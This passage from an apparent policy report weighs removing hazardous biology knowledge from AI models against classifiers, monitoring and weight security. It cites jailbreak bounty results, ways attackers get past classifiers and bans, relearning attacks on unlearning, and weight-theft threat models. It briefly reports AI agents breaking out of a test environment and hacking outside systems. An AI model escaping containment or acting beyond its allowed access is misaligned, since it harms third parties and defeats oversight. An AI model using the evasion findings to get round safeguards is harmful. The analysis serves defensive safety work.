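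Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot. The limit on false alarms seems at least as important. To keep the pair's total false alarm rate within 1 percent, each monitor has to use a stricter threshold, so it misses more. Even if the two monitors in the best pair had failed independently at those thresholds, together they would have missed 149 requests, hardly fewer than the 153 that the best monitor missed alone. Removing knowledge from the model adds no false alarms unless it changes the model's refusals. That is an advantage over adding another classifier, but a developer has to weigh it against the loss of legitimate biology knowledge.

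Training can also partly fix the blind spot. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels, it caught 89 percent of the answered requests in a held-out set, up from 24 percent. But it also wrongly flagged about 9 percent of harmless questions with alarming words, up from 0.4 percent. The results may not carry over to biology, because Karne left out 29 of the original requests, mostly biological ones, that the AI model writing the requests refused to rewrite.

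### Differences that arise by chance

Two models can also differ by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so a second run on the same data gives a slightly different model. If the two models had different weaknesses, a developer might get some diversity just by training twice.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion weights each. The models came from 25 collections of training data, with three pretraining runs per collection and two separate runs of identical safety training after each. Every model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 attack prompts. The researchers then correlated how often each prompt succeeded against one model with how often it succeeded against another.

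The correlation in which prompts worked was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Which prompts work therefore depends more on the particular run than on the data, at least for these collections. However, the choice of data explained about half of the variation between models in how often attacks work.

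A correlation of 0.811 leaves too little diversity to give much protection. The team took the tenth of prompts that most often worked on one model and tried them on a model from another run with the same data. The prompts worked only about 7 percent less often on the second model. Chance differences between runs are thus a poor substitute for a safeguard that works in a different way.

But they can distort a test of removal. Chang and colleagues compared how often attacks worked on one model from each of two data collections. In 23 percent of these comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction from the difference between the averages of all six models for each collection. Testing three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the typical error of an estimate from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Someone who compares one filtered model with one unfiltered model could easily mistake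 a lucky run for an effect of the filter.

### The missing experiment

None of these three studies describes a model with hazardous knowledge removed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards all screen or steer the model, Karne tested monitors around ordinary models, and Chang and colleagues used data collections that differ in source and general filtering. No one has yet measured the correlation that matters most here, between failures of removal and failures of refusals and classifiers.

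To measure whether safeguards fail on the same attempts, an experiment needs to run the same set of attempts against four arrangements of safeguards. "Off" means a helpful-only model with no classifiers. The numbers are invented and show useful answers per 1,000 attempts.

| Other safeguards | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Share that survives removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 800 | 120 | 15% |
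| On | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The top row gives the result of testing removal alone, and the bottom row shows what removal adds to a working service. If removal and the other safeguards failed independently, the two percentages would be about the same. In this example, the developer would expect 9 successes based on the top row (15 percent of 60) but would get 24. Removal would still stop 36 attempts that everything else had missed. The bottom row also includes any effect of removal on the model's refusals, which a test of the filter alone would leave out.

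The team should pretrain at least three filtered and three unfiltered models, because runs differ by chance, and treat them all alike after that. EleutherAI's released models include only one run of each kind, so they would be enough only for a pilot. Unlearning takes less compute to test because the original and unlearned models come from the same pretraining run, so the team doesn't need to pretrain new ones.

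The team could follow Nikolić and colleagues by training the models to refuse harmless questions about the removed subject, then use those questions as the attempts. A few hundred questions with short written answers would be enough, including some on topics that the filter probably missed. Each question should appear in several forms: plain, reworded to be more or less explicit, written by skilled testers, and accompanied by a passage that supplies the answer. The team should report a separate table for each form, since removal and the input classifier are most likely to fail together when the passage is supplied.

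The developer should also test the same six models on harmless biology questions, to compare how many attempts removal stops with how many legitimate answers it makes worse.

### How many attempts are enough

The bottom row of the table takes the most testing to estimate, because few attempts get past the other safeguards. Suppose those safeguards let through 1 percent of 3,000 attempts, and removal fails on 13 of those 30. The estimated failure rate is 43 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 61 percent. If 100 attempts got through instead of 30, the margin would be roughly ten points either way.

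Testers can do less work by collecting attempts that succeed against the unfiltered service and replaying them on the filtered one. This could make removal look more effective than it is, because attempts selected for working on one model tend to work less often on another, as Chang and colleagues found. Replaying them on a second unfiltered model would show how much of the drop is unrelated to removal. Testers should also attack the filtered service from scratch, since some attempts may work only there.

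Sometimes a test finds no joint failures at all. That doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

p is about 1 percent with 300 attempts, 0.1 percent with 3,000, and 0.01 percent with 30,000. If people made 1,000 harmful attempts a year, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about one success a year, and a test of 3,000 attempts with no successes could not rule that out.

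The attempts have to be independent, and repeated tries at the same question are not. Suppose the 3,000 attempts are 300 questions asked ten times each. If tries at the same question agree as closely as repeated attacks did on Alotaibi and Ahmed's undefended model, with a correlation of 0.62, they are worth roughly

3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.62) ≈ 456

independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 0.7 percent. If all ten tries always gave the same result, it would be 1 percent. The correlation may well be different when failures are rare, so this is only a rough correction, but it favors asking more questions over repeating the same ones.

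The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. Attackers who adapt to a stack of safeguards usually succeed more often than a fixed set of attempts would indicate. After the fixed test, the developer should therefore give skilled testers time to attack the complete service. The developer should then report the number of failures, what the testers tried and how long they spent.

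## Protection if weights are stolen, leaked or misused by insiders

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the classifiers and account checks that protect the complete service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), concludes that a thief can easily misuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring". The thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 per million.

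Classifiers, account checks and usage monitoring run on the developer's systems, so they don't protect a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Refusal training and circuit breaking are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Refusals built into pretraining resisted one kind of tampering, though only in small models. The remaining protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, mainly by filtering the training data, because unlearning can be easy to reverse. In one test, 60 samples were enough to undo a standard unlearning method.

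Even filtering can only make a thief's work harder. In EleutherAI's experiments, no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying a passage that contained the answer, and a thief can do both. The value of filtering therefore depends on how likely theft is, who the thieves are and how long filtering delays them.

### How likely theft is

By mid-2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

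In late September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on their defenses and on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their models' weights. Alper adds in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Reuters' report on the letters, that few thefts of model weights are publicly known.

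Neither of two later insider cases is a known theft of a flagship model's weights. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies.

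The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone notices them, so a developer could lose its weights without finding out.

A more useful question is which attackers a company's defenses could stop. Experts and companies now commonly use five security levels that RAND defined with the help of 32 interviews.

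| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts, but not insiders | Not specified |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
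| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at security level 2. The defenses at level 3 cover insiders but are not meant to stop a capable state. RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 is meant to stop. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for level 5.

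In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Lisa Thiergart gave a roughly similar estimate in an undated talk, *Security*. She thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

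If these estimates are right, the leading companies cannot count on stopping a determined state, and their protection against their own employees may be incomplete. Some experts told RAND that the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

None of this gives a probability of theft. The earlier calculation used an assumed probability of 1 percent a year, with alternatives from 0.1 to 10 percent. A company that hasn't reached level 3 would have trouble justifying an estimate as low as 0.1 percent, because protection against insiders begins at level 3.

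### What relearning costs a thief

EleutherAI's hostile fine-tuning used two H200 processors for about 17 hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. The model was small, though, and the computation needed for a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A thief would probably also need several runs, assumed to be 20 in the table, to find settings that work.

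| | Model with 6.9 billion weights | Model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 34 processor-hours, $136 | 3,400 processor-hours, $13,600 |
| Twenty runs | 680 processor-hours, $2,720 | 68,000 processor-hours, $272,000 |

The thief also needs enough processors at once to hold a flagship model, whose weights can take up terabytes. A well-funded criminal group could pay for all of this, and the cost is trivial for a state. But EleutherAI's filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after the full run, so this spending would achieve only partial recovery.

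The training text may cost more than the computing. EleutherAI used papers that other researchers had already collected and labeled. Building the WMDP material cost over $200,000, about 1,500 times the price of the small run. That figure probably overstates a thief's costs, since it includes expert review and questions on chemistry and cybersecurity. A thief who is a virologist may already have a good collection of papers, but others would have to find out which papers matter and then judge whether the retrained model's answers are right.

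A data filter produces a record of the documents it removed, which is close to a ready-made training set for anyone who has the weights and wants to teach the model the removed material. The developer needs that record to check the filter for mistakes, so deleting it at once would be unwise, but the developer should store it on separate systems from the weights.

Some thieves can give the stolen model a paper containing the removed knowledge instead of retraining the model, and no classifier will screen the paper. Removal then delays the thief only if the task needs background knowledge that no single paper supplies. It is unknown how much that matters for a long task.

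### Which thieves the insurance works against

A state with a weapons program has its own biologists, laboratories and computing, so removing dangerous knowledge from a model would probably delay it very little. It may not even need the weights if it can steal the research know-how behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to this know-how. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is also in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts consulted for the paper rated human routes to it, such as careless talk or recruited staff, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. A state that steals the know-how can train its own model without the developer's data filtering.

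Technical know-how appears to have been easy to reach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. One person told the newspaper that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

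Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model should work best against a small group that can run and fine-tune the model but has no trained biologist. Such a group would gain the most from an expert assistant and would have the most trouble collecting the text needed to restore the knowledge. It could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary examples, but the model would still lack the facts. The attackers that RAND's third security level is meant to stop include well-resourced terrorist organizations, so a company below that level should take this case seriously.

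A public leak is different, because removal then has to hold against everyone who downloads the model. Most of them will have no interest in biology and no means of relearning it, but it takes only one person to restore the knowledge and publish the result. Suppose that n people are able to do this and each has an independent chance p of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one does is

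1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, that comes to 63 percent for 100 capable people and 95 percent for 300. After a leak, filtering may therefore give the developer and public health authorities some months to prepare, but the developer shouldn't count on years.

Customers can leak weights too. RAND's list of settings to protect includes on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own computers. The developer then depends on that organization's security as well as its own. Data filtering and unlearning have a clear advantage here over classifiers, which the customer's staff might be able to switch off.

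### How long the insurance lasts

A stolen model is less of a threat once anyone can download an equally helpful one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claims it is on par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as performing near the frontier.

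If R is the time a thief needs to restore the missing knowledge and G is the time until an open-weight model offers the same hazardous help, then

protected time = the smaller of R and G

Suppose a thief steals a model's weights, and an equally helpful open-weight model appears six months later. If the stolen model can relearn the removed knowledge in two months, removal protects for two months. If more thorough filtering extends relearning to a year, removal still protects for only six months, because the thief can then use the open-weight model instead.

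A small G is the best argument against removing hazardous knowledge to protect against theft, but general ability isn't the same as hazardous knowledge. An open-weight model may match a flagship at coding and still know less virology, and its developer may also have filtered its training data. A company that wants to use this argument should test its own model and the leading open-weight models on the same biology questions. Each new flagship also starts a new interval, so removal can remain useful if the developer repeats it for every model.

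Over a longer period, the cost of training a comparable model also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the same performance would take an eighth of the computation after two years. More groups could then afford to train an unfiltered model instead of stealing a filtered one.

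### The complete copy in the safe

Removing knowledge from a model gives no protection if the thief takes a version that still has it. RAND lists access to extra, less secure copies as one way attackers get sensitive data, and warns that model weights remain exposed if such copies exist, however good the other defenses are.

The risk of a complete model being stolen depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. A filtered model never had the knowledge, so no complete copy exists unless the developer trains one. With unlearning and selective gradient masking, the developer can keep the complete model to correct mistakes, but that copy is more useful to thieves than the deployed one. A developer that unlearns a topic mainly to protect against theft should delete the original weights or guard them more strictly than the deployed ones. An unfiltered version kept for approved users should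 also be guarded more strictly.

The earlier invented example shows how much these objections can matter. Removal prevented 33.1 units of expected harm a year through the API and 10 units from stolen weights. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a thief gets a complete copy. Suppose also that half of the thief's attempts come after an open-weight model offers the same help, which is plausible because a thief can go on using a copy for years after the developer has replaced the model on its service. The benefit on stolen weights is then

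10 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5

and the total falls from 43.1 to 36.6 units. If the downsides of removal are worth 40 units, as in that example, removal no longer pays at a 1 percent chance of theft. The chance would have to be about 2 percent a year, up from about 0.7 percent. The developer can bring it back down by securing or deleting the complete copy, which costs much less than a better filter. It has no control over what other companies release.

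### Copies made through the API

Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. They can distill it by sending many requests through its API and training their own model on the answers, although most developers forbid competitors to do this.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The agencies say this has gone on since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government is probably aware of it. The companies allegedly use gray-market resellers to hide their location, which also helps them evade safeguards.

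Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the examples in CISA's advisory concern reasoning, coding, AI agents and specialized work such as legal tasks. They don't include biological weapons. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, but still defended legitimate distillation and open-weight models.

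Whether removing knowledge from a model limits a copy trained on its answers depends on what other text the copy was trained on. A company able to copy a flagship model will usually start from a model it pretrained on its own text.

| Model being copied | Copier's own data lacks the hazardous text | Copier's own data includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | The copy lacks it too, unless it can infer the facts | The copy has the knowledge from the copier's data |
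| Knowledge present, classifiers on | The copy can learn from the hazardous answers that get through | The copy has the knowledge, and the answers may add to it |

Training a model to imitate another cannot extract facts that the source model lacks. But it also doesn't erase knowledge the imitating model already has. A model pretrained on unfiltered biology data would probably keep that knowledge while imitating a flagship model trained on filtered data, much as the bilingual student model in the experiment by Lee and colleagues kept its Korean.

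The copy can also inherit general skills, and these may be the larger problem. Even if the flagship lacks virology knowledge, another model can learn from it how to plan, write code and work through a long scientific task. If that model already has the virology knowledge, it will then have both the knowledge and the skills. Removing the knowledge from the flagship can't prevent this, and neither can biology classifiers, because the requests need not mention biology.

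Safety training may also be lost. According to Fox News, Anthropic argues that copies made by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but the mechanism is plausible, because a copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

The hazardous knowledge that leaks by accident is probably a small amount. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Suppose one exchange in a thousand had concerned hazardous biology and the safeguards had let 1 percent of those through. The copiers would have received

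16,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 160

hazardous answers, and removal could only have made some of those 160 useless. Someone who deliberately sends thousands of questions about pathogens is a different case. That person is misusing the API, and the calculation for that route already counts the attempts.

For distillation, then, monitoring matters more than removing knowledge. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that send as much traffic as a large company or run day and night. Providers can also give suspected copiers altered answers or quietly move them to a weaker model. A version with knowledge removed would be sensible for this, though it should also be worse at the skills that copiers want.

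### Insiders and internal use

An employee can use the company's own tools to do harm without copying the weights. RAND recommends that companies reduce the number of people with access to the weights, run programs to detect insider threats, and require staff to work with the weights through software that prevents copying. At level 3, it also recommends avoiding uses of the model that bypass monitoring. Some of its experts thought the weights could be secure only if perhaps a few dozen people or fewer had access, while others considered such a large reduction unnecessary or impractical.

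How much removal helps depends on the insider's job. A salesperson who uses a filtered model as an office assistant can't get the missing facts from it, even if nothing blocks the question. A researcher who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore the facts, and someone who manages the training data can read the removed documents directly. The last two groups are small, and the company can apply its strictest checks to them.

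Outsiders can also take over a staff account. Lebanon24, in an Arabic summary of a Vox article, reports that ethical hackers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. The summary does not mention any theft of weights. But if a staff account can reach a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, an intruder gets much of the benefit of stolen weights without moving terabytes of data.

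Developers still need helpful-only models to measure capabilities. Internal tests aren't covered by the account checks and monitoring that apply to customers unless the company builds similar checks for its staff.

Tests at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that internal use can cause harm outside the company. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers only days later. According to Alper, Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into outside systems, and Meta and Google say they have seen similar behavior.

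Removing hacking knowledge would have been the wrong remedy in OpenAI's case. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and the test would have been pointless on a model without that ability. OpenAI also sells help with programming and computer security, which draws on much of the same knowledge. The incident is a reason to isolate tests better and monitor them while they run.

Biology is easier to separate from ordinary work. An agent that writes software or tests a network doesn't need the details of virology, so a developer loses little by giving it a filtered model. If such an agent escaped from a test, it would start without the hazardous facts, although it could look for some of them if it had an internet connection. An agent in a biology test does need the knowledge, because the test is meant to show what a model with that knowledge can do.

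A developer could make the filtered model the default for its staff and internal agents. If it also needs an unfiltered version to measure biological capability, it can run that version on a system with no internet connection, require two people to approve each use, and store the logs where neither approver can change them.

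## How to decide whether an API-only model needs removal

If a developer is confident that nobody will steal the weights, it can assume that every user reaches the model through its service, where access controls, classifiers and usage monitoring apply. Removal then helps only when a harmful request gets past those safeguards. In the invented example, removal prevented 33.1 units of expected harm a year through the service. If the downsides of removal were equivalent to 40 units, a developer with secure weights would leave the knowledge in the model.

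Real developers don't know either number, but they can measure how often their classifiers fail and how much legitimate science a filter removes. They also choose whether to offer search and fine-tuning.

### What gets past the classifiers

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of a model guarded by prototype classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic focuses on these because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate is 4,720) and extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an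 unguarded model's.

That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic then built a more practical version and assessed it with automated tests, so the 3,000 hours are evidence only about the prototype. The practical version refused over 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

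The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closes much of this gap. Paid attackers tried to get four systems to answer eight questions, and Anthropic counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced at least six answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
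|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one only if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a detector on the model's activations first | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

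The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final system adds about 0.8 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the older one added 23.7 percent, as it did in 2025. A developer can no longer argue for removal by saying that good classifiers are too expensive.

The improvement in protection is less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The attackers found the final system's single vulnerability after 30 hours. It did not get the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, but six good answers out of eight could still be serious.

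Bounty results also understate what skilled attackers can do. None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't name them, but it thanks the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

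These results, like the mixed results from outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, suggest that current classifiers stop most attacks but that a determined expert can sometimes get past them.

### Corrections, bans and new accounts

A developer can often correct a classifier within days, but it has to decide what to filter from the training data before pretraining, when it may not know which topics will matter.

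Monitoring lets the developer act against the user as well as the request. Anthropic runs its nuclear-weapons classifier on a share of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company's testers triggered the classifier during routine work without knowing it was there, which is mild evidence that it works outside artificial tests.

How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly it comes and how easily the person can return. Suppose a monitor sees 10 percent of traffic and flags 94.8 percent of the hazardous exchanges it sees, the rate Anthropic measured on artificial prompts. The chance of a flag on each hazardous exchange is then

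0.10 × 0.948 = 9.5%

so a user gets about ten answers, on average, before a flag leads to a ban. Someone who needs 50 answers has less than a 1 percent chance of getting them all from one account, but could expect to finish with about five accounts. A disguised request would probably be harder to detect than an artificial test prompt, and one disguise might work repeatedly, so the real figures would be worse. Even so, making it difficult to open a fifth account may do as much good as improving the monitor.

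Removal can't identify or exclude anyone. On the other hand, opening a new account doesn't give an attacker a model with more knowledge.

### Guardrails that give the same answers as unlearning

If users see only a model's answers, a developer might get the benefits of unlearning without changing the weights. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested two simple alternatives. One was a standing instruction to answer incorrectly if a question could help create a weapon. The other was an input classifier, a small language model that judged whether a question would suit a general college exam. When it judged a question unsuitable, the main model was told to give a random wrong answer.

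The table compares these with two unlearning methods, SSD and RMU. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Lower scores are better on WMDP-Bio, and higher scores are better elsewhere.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | College biology | Virology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Standing instruction | 48.7 | 54.9 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
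| Input classifier | 47.5 | 66.7 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

The input classifier did slightly better than SSD on WMDP-Bio and much better on harmless subjects. It removed far less than RMU, but RMU also reduced accuracy on ordinary virology to the level of guessing. Someone who wants to protect teaching and medicine could reasonably prefer the classifier.

It was a weak classifier, though. If the main model always gave a wrong answer when told to, the fall from 63.7 to 47.5 percent means that the classifier caught only about a quarter of the questions. If the model guessed at random instead, the classifier caught about 42 percent. (Both estimates assume that the caught questions were of average difficulty.)

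A later paper, *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), sorts examples of unwanted text into clusters and has a language model write a refusal rule for each. A request that is far from every cluster passes without further checks. For the rest, a model reads the most relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. On one model with 14 billion weights, this method refused 96 percent of WMDP-Bio questions and 3 percent of MMLU questions, while a classifier adapted from Thaker and colleagues' work refused 47 and 28 percent. The developer can also restore a topic immediately by deleting its rule.

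Pan and Wang drew rules from the same benchmark they tested on, so the 96 percent figure is probably too optimistic for real requests. The 3 percent on MMLU is an average over many subjects, most of them far from biology, so the rate in virology could be much higher.

Thaker and colleagues limit their claim to users who ask plain questions and don't try to get around safeguards. For those users, a good guardrail may well be enough. They also found that unlearned models were more likely to invent an answer, while guardrails more reliably produced a refusal, which is better for a nurse with a legitimate question. But developers want removal mainly because of people who do try to get around safeguards, and the comparison didn't include them. A low score on plain questions doesn't justify unlearning, since a guardrail may achieve the same result.

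### The dispute over filtering a flagship model's data

Anthropic decided that data filtering was the wrong approach for chemical and biological weapons, and Jerry Wei, who co-wrote the 2026 classifier paper, has explained why. Deleting only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on the model's capabilities, and wider filters gave mixed results. He wrote that more research might have improved the wider filters, but they would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. He did not rule it out for threats whose subject matter has few legitimate uses.

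This may be consistent with the 33 percent reduction that Chen and colleagues reported in August 2025. The filtered model in that experiment kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and a company that wants assurance about a flagship model could fairly call that a small effect.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed other researchers to Wei's explanation. Kyle O'Brien, who led the data filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed it but wanted more evidence before anyone drew conclusions. He asked how sophisticated Anthropic's filter was, how much related knowledge the model lost, whether the tests used exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

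He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects. In his team's work, adding more general biology to the training data prevented most of the loss of legitimate knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, it may have overestimated the harm to science. O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to make a crude filter precise, and suggested giving most users a filtered model and registered scientists a different one.

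This reflects a disagreement about how well filtering works as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their small models grew, but a flagship model may be better at working out what a filter removed. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the difficulty of reconciling positive results from his team and Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI, and calls for fully public research on how filtering changes with scale. A commenter replied that a model that knows plenty of chemistry and biology should be able to generalize, so one so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart. No public experiment has settled the question for a flagship model.

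OpenAI has used such a filter on a closed-weight model at least once. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Goldman (2025) quotes the model card for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, where the company says it reused "the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". GPT-4o was available only through OpenAI's services, so OpenAI evidently thought the filter was worth using there too. How much text the filter removed, and whether it made GPT-4o less helpful to an attacker, is not clear from the quotation. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

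Wei's account is the better guide to how filtering would likely affect a flagship model, since it comes from a company that trains them. But his conclusion mainly counts against a filter broad enough to replace classifiers, and a narrow filter that adds a little protection behind them needs to meet a much lower standard.

### What an attacker gets after a successful jailbreak

The argument for removal rests on the attacks that other safeguards fail to stop. EleutherAI claims only that classifiers can greatly reduce attacks on closed-weight models but are unlikely to stop them all, so filtering "can still be relevant". A universal jailbreak defeats most of the service's real-time protection, and the quality of the answers then depends on the knowledge left in the model.

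Anthropic's view that a weapon would require many answers also strengthens the case for removal. Suppose a project needs 20 separate facts and each has a 10 percent chance of being missing from the model. If the gaps are independent, the chance that the model has all 20 is

0.9²⁰ = 12%

A filter that removed only a tenth of the knowledge would then block most projects. But suppose the attacker can find 95 percent of the missing facts by searching or by reading papers. Each fact is then unavailable only 0.5 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 20 rises to

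0.995²⁰ = 90%

Real gaps would cluster by topic, so neither figure is a forecast. But the calculation shows that removing a few very hard-to-find facts may help more than removing many that a search engine returns. WMDP-Bio is a poor test of this because many of its questions come from open-access papers.

Removal also works when the classifier correctly flags an answer but the system fails to stop it. In Anthropic's 2025 test, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak but was caused by a software fault that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Improving the classifier wouldn't have fixed that, but removing the facts from the model would have limited what those tokens could reveal.

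*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) gives a more demanding version of the argument. Roger points out that if unlearning only makes knowledge harder to reach, the next jailbreak may bring it out, so he hopes to remove the information from the weights altogether. Much of his essay concerns AI systems that might try to seize power, but he considers removal clearly useful against people who want help with biological weapons.

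Roger and Aghyad Deeb devised a test for whether unlearning has removed information from a model's weights. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asks about the others. The facts are unrelated, so learning some shouldn't help the model answer questions about the others. If accuracy on those rises sharply, they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods on four sets of facts, and none came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning. Roger concluded that current unlearning was "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

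API users who can't fine-tune a model can't repeat this test, but the developer can. A poor result is a warning even for an ordinary chat service.

Roger accepts that removal can't stop a model from misusing facts it is allowed to know, or from using facts supplied in the prompt. An agent with search also needs classifiers to block what it finds. Because even good classifiers sometimes fail, having them doesn't by itself make removal unnecessary. To decide whether to use both, the developer needs to know how often an attacker who gets past the classifiers could also have found the missing facts by searching.

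### Fine-tuning services and use without logs

The case for data filtering is considerably stronger if the API offers fine-tuning, because even harmless training examples can undo refusals and circuit breaking, but they don't supply facts the model never learned.

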